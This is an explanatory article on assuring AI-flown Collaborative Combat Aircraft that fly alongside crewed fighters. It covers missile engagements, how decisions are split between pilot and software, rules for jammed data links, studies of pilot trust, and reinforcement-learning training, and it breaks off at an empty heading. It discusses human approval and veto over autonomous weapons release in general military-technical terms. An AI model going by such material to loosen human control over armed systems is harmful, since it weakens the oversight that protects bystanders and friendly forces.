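# AI-flown fighter aircraft working with human pilots: how to assure them against surface-to-air missiles and unexpected threats

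## What AI-flown fighter aircraft are and what has to be assured

An AI-flown fighter aircraft is a combat jet in which software, rather than a human pilot, chooses the manoeuvres or tactics. This software is usually called an agent. Many agents are neural networks that learned by trial and error in simulation, while others follow hand-written rules. Both kinds are called "AI pilots". Agents have flown real fighters, including the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried safety pilots while it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The US Air Force has since ordered production of uncrewed jets that are meant to fight alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots.

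It is hard to predict how an AI-flown fighter will behave when someone fires a missile at it or when it meets something that was not in its training.

### What the agent controls

Some agents read the aircraft's speed, height and attitude and the position of any opponent many times a second, and each time output a stick deflection and a throttle setting. The flight-control computer converts the stick deflection into movements of the control surfaces, as it does for a human pilot in any modern fighter. Other agents give higher-level commands, such as a new heading and height, or a decision to intercept one aircraft and ignore another, which ordinary autopilot software then carries out.

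The level at which an agent controls the aircraft matters a good deal for safety. An agent that directly commands the stick and throttle can use the aircraft's full performance, but it can also fly the aircraft into the ground. An agent that can only request headings and altitudes must stay within the autopilot's limits, which probably makes the aircraft somewhat less agile.

The Air Force's new uncrewed jets keep the two levels in separate software packages. Flight autonomy handles stability, the autopilot, take-off, landing and holding a planned path. Mission autonomy turns a human's directive into tactics and commands the flight autonomy to carry them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* makes this distinction in reporting on a test crash. Investigators traced the crash to an autopilot error about the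 aircraft's weight and balance, so only flight autonomy failed.

The software that chooses an aircraft's tactics can be changed in the middle of a sortie while the airframe and autopilot stay the same, as a flight in February 2026 showed. Tyler Gavin, an engineer at the manufacturer Anduril, described the flight in Aerospace America (2026), the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Flight autonomy took the jet to the test airspace. Control then passed to a mission package from another company, Shield AI, which flew a set of planned tasks, and then to Anduril's own mission package, which flew the same tasks before the aircraft landed. Being able to switch packages is convenient for the buyer, but it makes evidence about behaviour harder to collect, because what testers learned about one package does not automatically hold for its replacement.

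*The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "autonomous" for aircraft that can follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions. The Air Force usually writes "semi-autonomous". Under both descriptions, a human still sets the purpose. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger, an officer on the programme quoted in Aerospace America, described "intent-based commands", in which the pilot states what should happen and the machine works out the procedure. Anduril chose not to use the older arrangement, in which an operator on the ground flies the aircraft with a remote stick and throttle.

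### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force calls these jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The cheaper, uncrewed CCA is meant to fly ahead of or beside an expensive crewed aircraft, where it can carry extra missiles and sensors and take some of the risk. The programme buys CCA in batches of designs called increments, and Increment 1 has two designs.

General Atomics, an established maker of military drones, builds the FQ-42A Vengeance. Anduril, a much younger company, builds the FQ-44A Fury. The Y in YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A marks the prototypes. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the Vengeance has stealthy features and can carry weapons in an internal bay, which keeps its radar reflection small, while the Fury carries its weapons under the wings and derives from a drone intended to play the enemy in pilot training. An agent flying an aircraft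 that radar detects sooner has a different problem to solve, so even the same mission software may need separate evidence on each airframe.

Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. A U.S. Air Force news listing dates the official announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, to 17 June. The contracts cover the first three production lots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The price is classified, but Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the portfolio, put it at under roughly $30 million an aircraft, a third of the cost of an F-35.

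Officials have given several planned fleet sizes, for different dates. The June announcement gave figures of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). Going from 150 to 500 in two or three years means adding about 115 to 175 aircraft a year. Anduril has sized its Ohio factory for up to 150 a year, so the goal looks feasible on paper. The figure of 1,000 dates from 2023 and was based on two CCAs for each of 300 F-35s and 200 fighters of a planned new type (Rosenberg, *AFA 2024*, 2024). By 2024 the service was considering more than two per crewed fighter, which would leave each pilot with less attention for each aircraft.

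Companies are still competing to write the mission software. In February 2026 the Air Force named two suppliers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Collins Aerospace, part of the defence group RTX, supplied its Sidekick package for the General Atomics aircraft, and Shield AI supplied Hivemind for Anduril's. By then Sidekick had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Shield AI advertised that its software can "respond to unexpected conditions". Much of the task of assurance is to establish how far this supplier's claim is true of any such package.

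The June contracts widened the field to six companies from which the Air Force can order mission software for six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition, and the Air Force intends to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. All six must build to a common government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that any package can run on any of the airframes, a policy the Air Force calls "software sold separately".

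In early December 2026, the aircraft are further along than the software that will control them in combat. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported in July that the first Ohio-built Fury had left the production line, and *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reported the delivery of a Vengeance to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September. An F-22 pilot has directed a Fury from the cockpit, and by the end of November each design had fired its first air-to-air missile in a test. An Experimental Operations Unit is working out how squadrons would use the aircraft. But the first round of the software contest is only now ending. The primary mission package, which will determine how hundreds of these jets react to a threat, does not have a supplier, and any flaw in it would be present in every aircraft that runs it.

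Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead*, reports that as many as six designs could go forward in Increment 2, whose concept phase may end by May 2027. The common standard should make it easier to move an agent onto these designs, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave well on them.

### How a surface-to-air missile engagement unfolds

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) is a missile fired at an aircraft from the ground or a ship. Radar-guided SAMs are the main danger to a jet at medium or high altitude, and engagements with them follow the same stages almost everywhere.

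A surveillance radar first searches a large volume of sky, returning to any one spot every few seconds, often enough to show that something is there and roughly where it is heading. The crew, or their computer, then has to decide whether the contact is hostile.

A second radar, or a different mode of the first, then tracks the chosen aircraft, updating its position many times a second. A computer uses these positions to predict where the aircraft will be when a missile could reach it.

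After launch, the missile's motor burns for seconds and pushes it to several times the speed of sound. In most designs the missile then coasts, losing speed steadily and losing more each time it turns. There are three common ways to guide it. A ground station may track both missile and target and radio steering commands to the missile. The missile may home on the echoes of a ground radar that keeps its beam on the target. Or it may switch on its own small radar for the last part of the flight. Many systems combine these methods, using commands from the ground at first and homing at the end.

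An aircraft's information about a surface-to-air threat comes mostly from its radar warning receiver, a set of antennas and a computer that measures incoming radar signals and compares them with a library of known ones. If the receiver finds a match, it shows the type of radar and its direction. It can often tell whether the radar is searching or tracking, because a tracking beam stays on the aircraft instead of sweeping past. It is much worse at estimating distance, and it detects radars rather than missiles. A launch may produce a recognisable change in the signal or none at all, and a heat-seeking missile emits no radar signal. Some aircraft also carry sensors that look for the flash or heat of a rocket motor, but these have blind spots and limited range.

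There is little time to respond to a missile. In round numbers that belong to no particular weapon, a missile that averages one kilometre per second, launched from 40 kilometres away at an aircraft that is not closing the distance, arrives after 40 seconds. If the first unmistakable sign is the missile's own radar coming on at 10 kilometres, ten seconds remain. In that time a person or the software has to recognise the threat, choose a response (turning, changing height, jamming, releasing decoys) and carry it out. The aircraft needs several seconds just to change direction by a useful amount.

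Having only those seconds to respond is the best argument for letting an agent react on its own. Sending a message to a pilot in another aircraft, waiting for a decision and getting the reply could easily use up ten of them, even if the radio link works. The short time also makes mistakes hard to catch, because a human supervisor has equally little time to veto a bad reaction.

Air forces expect to face layers of SAMs rather than a single site they could fly around. Long-range systems threaten high-altitude aircraft a hundred kilometres or more away, medium-range systems cover the space below and between them, and guns and shoulder-fired missiles cover the lowest few kilometres. Because the Earth curves, a radar on flat ground has a line of sight to an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 400 kilometres away, but to one at 100 metres from only about 50. Flying low therefore hides an aircraft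 from distant radars but brings it within reach of short-range weapons, some of which need no radar. The layers also share information, so one site can search while another prepares to fire without transmitting until the last moment. Many launchers can move within minutes, so a map of their positions goes out of date. Together with fighters and the jamming of radio links and satellite navigation, these defences create what military writers call contested airspace, where neither side can count on flying without serious opposition. The Air Force says it wants CCAs for this setting.

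### Four questions about one aircraft

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It differs from trust, which may have little justification. A pilot may trust a wingman's software after only a few good flights, or distrust it after one odd turn that was in fact correct. Assurance also applies only to a stated use. Evidence that an agent patrols well over a test range in the Mojave Desert supports using it for patrols in similar conditions, but gives much weaker support for using it to fly the same aircraft between missile sites.

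"Will it behave acceptably?" is too coarse to test, because the aircraft could fail in four quite separate ways.

The aircraft must stay flyable, which means staying under control, keeping within the loads its structure can bear, staying clear of the ground, and keeping enough fuel to get back. Engineers know most of these limits as numbers before the first flight, so a computer can check the aircraft against them from moment to moment.

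A CCA must avoid harming friends and bystanders. It flies close to crewed aircraft and may carry live weapons. It could collide with its own leader, stray into a civil air route or treat the wrong radar contact as an enemy. A minimum distance from friendly jets is easy to specify, but deciding whether a radar contact is a friendly jet requires judgement based on incomplete data.

No fixed limit can determine whether the aircraft does its job, because success depends on an opponent who is trying to make the mission fail. An aircraft that turned for home whenever a radar came on would stay flyable and harm nobody, but it would be useless. Under the contract terms, the Air Force will pay the full licence fee for mission software only if it delivers the combat capability that operators need, as measured by their feedback and the software's combat performance. This incentive is sensible, but it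 also gives suppliers a reason to favour boldness, which makes separate evidence of safety more important.

The aircraft has to carry out human directives, stay within its permissions and stop when told to. Aerospace America reports that in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where XQ-58 drones stand in for CCAs, Maj. Trent McMullen's team required agents to ask permission before taking even a simulated shot. The requirement applied both to agents that ran on hand-written rules and to those that ran on neural networks trained by trial and error. Checking that an agent waits for permission is fairly simple, but it is harder to check that the agent has understood a brief order as the pilot meant it.

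The answers can also conflict. Obeying an order to hold position may mean losing the aircraft, and the sharpest turn away from a missile may cut across a friendly aircraft's path. Someone has to decide before the flight which consideration takes priority, because there won't be time to do so in the air.

### Closed worlds and open ones

In a closed world, the rules are fixed and the kinds of things an agent can meet are all known beforehand. Chess is the standard example. A practice dogfight comes close, since two aircraft of known performance fight within sight of each other, using only guns and staying above an agreed minimum height. The agent will still reach positions it has never seen, but all of them consist of familiar parts, and testers can run enough simulated fights to estimate how often it fails.

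An open world can contain novelties, which are kinds of objects, events or opponents that were absent from the design and the training. A radar that behaves unlike anything in the simulator is a novelty, and more runs of the same simulator will not show how the agent handles it. A known missile arriving from an unusual angle is merely unfamiliar, because it is a new combination of known elements, and wide training may well cover it.

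DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, treats this as unfinished work. Its earlier programme, Air Combat Evolution, developed agents for fights within visual range. DARPA's *AIR* describes a successor for fights beyond visual range, where several aircraft on each side find one another with sensors and shoot from a distance. The agency lists difficulties that earlier research avoided, including changing conditions in open-world problems, uncertain knowledge of the adversary and of one's own side, and deception. These difficulties are milder in a close dogfight, where the opponent is in view.

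An invented sortie illustrates the difference. A pilot in an F-35 leads two CCAs into contested airspace, with orders to patrol a line and watch for enemy fighters. Intelligence officers have listed two SAM sites, one to the north and one to the south, and the planned route runs through the gap between their ranges. A neutral country's border lies beyond the northern site. The first CCA flies 40 kilometres ahead of the pilot, and the second flies three kilometres off the first one's wing. The pilot's last directive to both was to hold the patrol line.

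A radar then switches on 35 kilometres ahead of the first CCA, where the list shows nothing. The warning receiver gives a direction but no reliable distance, and the signal matches no entry in its library. A few seconds later the beam stops sweeping and stays on the aircraft. Jamming has made the link to the pilot intermittent. If a missile leaves the ground now and averages one kilometre per second, and the CCA keeps flying towards it at 250 metres per second, they meet in 28 seconds.

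The agent's choice bears on all four questions. A maximum-rate turn with full fuel and weapons could overstress the aircraft or make it lose control. Turning one way crosses the path of the second CCA, and turning the other way leads towards the northern site and the neutral border. Retreating abandons the patrol line and leaves the pilot without the sensors meant to scan ahead, while staying risks losing both the jet and its sensors. As for obedience, the pilot gave the order to hold the line before anyone knew of the third site, and a new order may arrive late or not at all.

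The radar's identity is also uncertain. It could belong to a missile system that intelligence officers have never recorded, or to a familiar one in a mode that its owners had kept for wartime. It could also be a decoy, a cheap transmitter meant to scare aircraft off the route, or a friendly unit in the wrong place. The right response depends on which it is, but in the first few seconds the agent has only a direction and an unmatched signal, which are the same in every case.

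## Dividing the work between the pilot and the aircraft

Choices the designers made long before take-off determined whether the first CCA in that sortie turns away at once or waits for the pilot. For each function, they could pick from four basic arrangements: a human does the job, the software proposes an action and waits for a human's approval, the software acts while a human watches and can veto, or the software acts alone within limits that people set beforehand.

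In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, a primer from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Hobbs and Li (2023) use "human in the loop" for a human approving the software's decisions, "human on the loop" for a human supervising the software, and "human out of the loop" for software acting alone. They say approval works for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route, because the human needs time to understand the situation and judge the proposal. Supervision fits a process that moves too fast for anyone to approve every step. Acting alone may be appropriate where regular communication with a human is impossible.

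It also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. A needless turn wastes fuel and takes the aircraft off the patrol line for a minute or two, but the harm from a missile hitting the wrong aircraft is permanent. A veto therefore gives fairly good protection against a bad turn but almost none against a bad shot, which may be over before the supervisor has read the message.

### From flying to firing

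Flying is the easiest function to hand over to the aircraft. A fighter needs control corrections many times a second, so a radio link that drops out or lags would make remote control dangerous. Remote control would also require one person per aircraft. The aircraft therefore keeps itself stable, and the human decides only where it should go and roughly how.

There are only seconds to evade a missile, which favours letting the agent start the manoeuvre and the pilot cancel it. But if the agent evades whenever a radar beam stays on the aircraft, an enemy with a few cheap transmitters can repeatedly force it off course. One compromise is for the agent to respond mildly to weak evidence, such as with a shallow turn that keeps the patrol line within reach, and to make the full manoeuvre only on strong evidence of a launch. The pilot can still make earlier decisions that allow more time, such as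 whether to route the whole flight around a search radar.

Searching is mostly safe to automate, because passive sensors don't reveal the aircraft and software can point them better than a busy human can. But radar transmissions can reveal the aircraft, and perhaps the pilot flying behind it, so a designer might want the pilot to approve switching the radar on or to set a rule in advance for when it can be used.

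Software is good at working out which CCA is closest to a contact and which ones have enough fuel and missiles left to attack it. Deciding that the contact is an enemy can depend on information that never reaches the aircraft's computer, such as a late change to a friendly unit's route or a political decision about a neutral country. That is a good reason to make a human approve the choice of target. But the pilot often sees only what the software displays, and if the display is wrong or the pilot is hurried, the pilot approves the choice without really checking it.

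The case for human approval is strongest for releasing weapons, because the act is irreversible and because the law and Pentagon policy on human judgement over force apply to it. The agents in the Eglin tests needed approval even for a simulated shot. But an aircraft whose link to the pilot is jammed can't get approval, and a good firing position may last only seconds. Beyond visual range there is often more time, since the two sides usually detect each other well before either can shoot. A pilot could then approve one particular target for a limited period and let the software choose when to launch. The pilot would still make the most important decision, which target to attack, provided the software doesn't lose the approved contact and pick up another in its place.

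### Command by intent

Under this division of work, the pilot sends the CCA a task and some limits. In the invented sortie, the task was the patrol, and the limits might be a range of altitudes, a time to leave, the neutral border and a ban on firing without permission.

Mission autonomy works out the rest: a route along the line, a speed that will make the fuel last, the spacing from the second CCA and where each aircraft should point its sensors. It revises all of this as things change. If a contact appears, it has to determine whether the existing order covers the situation or whether to refer it to the pilot.

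The aircraft's reports to the pilot matter as much as the pilot's orders. A bare acknowledgement proves only that the order arrived. It is safer for the aircraft to send back its interpretation of the order, perhaps as a line drawn on the pilot's map, so that the pilot can spot a misunderstanding before it matters. After that, the pilot mainly needs to know when the aircraft cannot comply, when it needs permission, and when and why it has departed from the order. A steady stream of routine messages would make these reports easy to miss.

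Short orders save the pilot time but are easier to misread. "Hold the patrol line" could mean staying on it even if the aircraft is lost, or it could mean watching that airspace from wherever is safest. A human wingman would know which was meant from the briefing and years of shared training. For the software, someone has to write down the priorities beforehand or give the pilot a quick way to state them.

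Pilots have so far sent most of these orders from tablets. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over a Nevada test range used one to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The tablet worked with a computing module on the fighter that was designed to make new software easier to add, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Bolt Flight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists the kinds of task an F-22 gave an MQ-20 in a live drill: coordinated manoeuvres, flying to waypoints, a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat. Engaging a threat leaves the software much more to interpret than flying to a waypoint does, so "directed" can cover very different amounts of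 delegation.

### The October 2026 flight and Emerald Flag

Crewed fighters first flew beside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026, without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled one YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and issued high-level tactical directives. The drone's autonomy software carried them out as dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had already tried the arrangement in software simulation, with the real computers connected to a simulation, and on the aircraft itself. The Air Force chose the F-22 because it will be the first type to work with CCAs in service.

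This was an advance on the MQ-20 flights because the drone was one of the designs the Air Force is buying. It showed that an order sent from a fighter's cockpit to a CCA's mission software could produce sensible flying. But one pilot with one drone is the easy case, because the pilot didn't have to divide attention among several aircraft and there was no chance of miscommunication between drones.

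The drones have since begun to work as a group. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. If CCAs can keep their own spacing and divide tasks among themselves, a pilot can give one order to the whole group. The pilot then gives fewer orders per aircraft, but also knows less about what each one will do.

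The Emerald Flag exercise will be a harder test. The 96th Test Wing at Eglin has led the series since 2020, usually with a focus on networks and command systems. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in early December 2026 to take part. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the trip gave outsiders a first idea of their range.

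Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, had set out the aims in September. The exercise would be the first live run of the whole chain with CCAs, as part of an attack that mixes older and newer crewed fighters. Bartlett expected the CCA part to be small and hoped it would build trust. Some of the questions were basic, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The aircraft have just arrived, and there are no findings yet.

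### One missile and four aircraft

A pilot doesn't have time to direct every response personally. In an invented example, a missile site fires from 30 kilometres away and the missile averages 900 metres per second, so it arrives after about 33 seconds. The pilot notices the launch after 10 seconds and has four CCAs in the area, any of which could be the target. Each needs its own order, because a turn that saves one may carry another towards the missile or into a neighbour. If each decision takes 6 seconds, the pilot finishes the fourth at 34 seconds, after the missile has arrived.

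| CCA | Order arrives (seconds after launch) | Time left before the missile arrives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 17 seconds |
| Second | 22 | 11 seconds |
| Third | 28 | 5 seconds |
| Fourth | 34 | None |

The fourth order arrives just under a second too late, and the third is probably useless too. If an aircraft needs 8 seconds to turn far enough to make a difference, its order must arrive within 25 seconds of launch, and only two of the four aircraft get theirs in time.

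In general, the *n*th aircraft gets its order at *d* + *n* × *p* seconds, where *d* is the delay before the pilot notices the launch and *p* is the time per decision. This must be less than the missile's flight time minus the time the manoeuvre takes. Cutting each decision to 3 seconds would save all four aircraft. Noticing the launch instantly would also save them, but the last order would arrive with about a second to spare. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the pilot is also flying a fighter, which may be the missile's target.

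A single order to all four to defend themselves would go out at 16 seconds, well before the deadline. But the pilot would have decided only that they should evade, and the agents would still have to choose how. The pilot would have used those 6 seconds to approve an evasion that the agents could have started themselves. If each agent starts turning as soon as it has good evidence of a launch, the pilot can use the same seconds to stop a turn that looks wrong. This veto is only a partial safeguard, because one person can't check four simultaneous turns.

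Many decisions can wait until the missile has missed, such as whether to continue the patrol, attack the site, or send the second CCA to cover the gap. Others look urgent in the air, but people can settle them on the ground. These include whether a CCA may cross the neutral border to save itself, which of two CCAs gives way when their escape turns conflict, and whether a CCA should stay with the pilot's aircraft if leaving would expose it. These remain human decisions, which the agent applies in flight. The turn itself, the release of decoys and the avoidance of nearby aircraft cannot wait, and nobody can fully specify them beforehand.

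### When the data link is jammed

All of this assumes a working link, and an enemy will try to break it. Without the link, the aircraft cannot get guidance from the pilot, so it has to follow a rule the pilot already knows. Designers have four main options, which they can combine.

The aircraft can continue with its last order, which keeps the mission going and is easy for the pilot to predict. But that order may be out of date. In the invented sortie, for example, the jamming might have blocked a new order to leave the line.

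Holding means circling at an agreed place until contact returns. It keeps the aircraft from flying on into greater danger, and the pilot knows where to look for it. But holding burns fuel, and the enemy can predict the aircraft's path. A sensible holding point is well away from known defences, but some defences may be unknown, like the unlisted radar in the sortie.

Going home is usually the cautious choice for an unarmed drone over a test range. In a war, however, an enemy could use a jammer to send every CCA home, defeating them without firing a shot. The route back may also be dangerous, because an aircraft that answers no calls and flies towards its own side's air defences risks being mistaken for an attacker.

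Letting the agent act within limits set beforehand gives it the most freedom. It may evade, change its route or keep searching, as long as it stays inside a set area, keeps a fuel reserve and stops at a set time. Hobbs and Li allow for human-out-of-the-loop operation in such conditions. This option gets the most use out of the aircraft but needs the most evidence, because the agent must use its own judgement within limits that people wrote without knowing what the aircraft would meet. A cautious version would end permission to fire when the link is lost, unless a commander had explicitly extended it.

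Jamming usually makes a link intermittent. Messages may get through for two seconds in every ten, so the software needs a rule for when to treat contact as lost. If it waits too briefly, the aircraft will switch back and forth between behaviours, but if it waits too long, the aircraft will spend a dangerous amount of time waiting for an order that isn't coming. When contact returns, several old messages may arrive together, and the aircraft must check that they are genuine and discard any that newer orders have replaced. Two CCAs can also lose contact at different times, and they may collide if one circles while the other heads home along the same track, even though each is following its rule correctly.

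### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

How much of this supervision a pilot can actually do depends on the number of CCAs per pilot. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that past suggestions range from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and that the Air Force's current figure is unclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that in January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, who led the service's force design, said one fighter could control more drones than planners had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. The exact number was classified. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, was more cautious, warning a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected.

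They may both be right. Kunkel based his statement on testing and simulations, and a pilot may well be able to send orders to many drones. Cropsey was talking about interpreting what the drones send back and then deciding what to shoot, which most proposals leave to the human.

Public experiments don't settle how many uncrewed aircraft a fighter pilot can supervise. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four, even in complex situations, in a simulation of civil operations such as wildfire response. Those pilots worked at a ground station, with no aircraft of their own to fly and no enemy, so four is probably at the upper end of what to expect from a fighter pilot with similar tools.

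*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to the real job. Scielzo and Lin, from the simulation company CAE USA, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs against enemy air defences. Half were experienced military pilots and half had almost no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. Every mission contained five radar contacts, some real and some decoys, and the tablet gave each contact a confidence score that combined the CCAs' sensor readings. Participants were meant to treat any contact scoring above 80% as a real target, but the experimenters secretly controlled whether the scores were right. Participants could open the individual sensor readings to check.

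The experimenters made some fishing boats hostile in two of the missions to raise the workload, since participants had to steer around them. This had only a weak effect. In one mission, participants who reported a higher workload identified fewer contacts correctly (a correlation of −0.45) and followed fewer of the system's recommendations (−0.51). There was no such link in the other missions, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. They also kept the number of CCAs at four, so the results cannot show at what number a pilot's performance would start to fall.

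### Trust that is too high or too low

The same experiment gave clearer results about trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5 on the tablet as they flew. The average was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 where they were bad or started badly. In the second set of missions, the bad advice also made participants identify contacts less accurately, even though they trusted it less and had a way to check it.

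The results for missions in which the quality changed partway are more worrying. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, yet trust did not differ significantly from the mission where all five were good. When the first three were bad and the last two good, trust was about the same as in the mission where all five were bad. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. That is plausible, but the early recommendations were also the majority in each mixed mission, so the effect of order is hard to separate from that of overall quality. The paper's table of missions also contradicts its text on two of the four schedules, and the results make sense only if the text is right. If the finding holds, a pilot whose CCAs have sorted the first few contacts correctly is less likely to notice when an enemy starts to deceive those aircraft.

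Pilots can trust the software too much and rely on it in situations it handles badly. They can also trust it too little, either refusing its help where it is better than they are or checking each step so closely that they end up doing the work anyway. Hobbs and Li describe how a person can move quickly from too much trust to too little, because people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly after a single visible mistake. They also note that operators may rely on automation more when their workload is high. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on human approval, because pilots would check the machine least carefully when the battle is most confusing.

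DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tried to measure pilots' trust without relying on what they said about it. In the first phase, a team led by the company SoarTech modelled each pilot's trust using physiological data and data on how pilots used the system, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting agent could do. The team included the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace.

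Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), from the same two institutions, reported a similar live-flight experiment in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine pilots each worked on a mission-management task while an agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight, with nine combat scenarios in all. The researchers recorded how often pilots disconnected the agent, how much they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working. They assumed that a pilot who trusts the agent will keep looking at the other task. These measures tracked trust as recorded by conventional questionnaires, but did not yet show whether the trust was deserved. A pilot who never looks up may have correctly judged that the agent is good or may be ignoring a bad one, and only an independent measure of the agent's performance can distinguish the two cases.

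Later work, partly funded by the programme, tried to guide pilots' attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tracked pilots' gaze and head position during real combat manoeuvres in which an agent appeared to be in control. With an aid that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks, pilots performed those tasks better, reported more trust and had less mental workload. The gain in performance is encouraging, but higher trust is good only if the pilots would still have caught the agent's mistakes, so a test of the aid should include mistakes introduced on purpose.

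Asking people afterwards also has problems. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), the crew watched cockpit videos and flight data from their own test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, then rated their trust from 0 to 1. The ratings gave detailed curves of how trust rose and fell during a test sequence. But the crew already knew they had landed safely, which may have made the tense moments seem less tense.

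### Debriefing the machine

Fighter pilots correct much of their misplaced trust after they land, when they reconstruct the mission and ask each other why they did what they did. A CCA can't take part in that conversation, although its recorded data may contain most of what the pilots need.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building an AI assistant for this purpose called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). It takes in the mission plans and the data recorded during the mission, and pilots can then ask it about the CCA's behaviour. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, compares this to having the CCA's own pilot in the debriefing room. Pilots could find the same answers by searching the raw data by hand, but that takes far longer, and a debrief may raise dozens of questions. The idea came from an earlier laboratory project, which began after researchers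 saw how much a unit of Reaper drone crews relied on debriefs to improve its teamwork. The laboratory has given a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit for user testing.

Andrew Heier, who leads the work, says that ARCADE has the same problems of invented answers and bias as public language models, and that commercial models do not handle the language Air Force pilots use. ARCADE is also separate from the agent that flew the aircraft, so it relies on the log to explain what the agent did. If the agent followed written rules, the log can record which rule applied, and the explanation can be exact. If the agent was a neural network, the log may hold only its inputs and outputs, and ARCADE has to infer the reason.

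Suppose the first CCA turned south when the unknown radar locked on, and ARCADE explains that the CCA was avoiding the neutral border. The CCA might have turned for another reason, such as the second aircraft being to its north. Engineers can check the explanation by replaying the recorded situation to the same agent in simulation with the border removed. If the agent still turns south, the explanation was wrong, and a pilot who believed it would misjudge how the CCA will behave on the next sortie.

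## Training the agent to fly, fight and evade missiles

A neural network turns an aircraft south because similar turns scored well in training, not because it is following a written rule. The people who designed the scoring therefore decided much of how the aircraft behaves, often without meaning to.

### Learning from a score

Most neural-network agents for air combat learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent reads flight data (its observation) and issues a command (its action). The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that is high when the agent is doing well by the designers' measure. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In a neural network, the policy is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them so that actions followed by high rewards become more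 likely.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the whole flight, with later rewards discounted (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*). The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the first reward and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1.

The discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. One dogfighting agent from Lockheed Martin used a factor of 0.99 and moved its controls 50 times a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61% of its value (0.99 to the power of 50) and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. That is reasonable in a gunfight but would be a poor setting for an aircraft that must start turning 30 seconds before a missile arrives.

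An agent that always fights the same opponent learns to beat only that one. Self-play avoids this by making the agent fight copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory kept a store of frozen past versions of its agent and trained the newest version against them, matching it with the more skilled ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, the laboratory added a copy of it to the store and repeated the process. Self-play produces a wide range of tactics, but all the opponents use the same simulated aircraft and weapons, so it can't teach the agent about a missile that the simulator lacks.

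### The AlphaDogfight Trials

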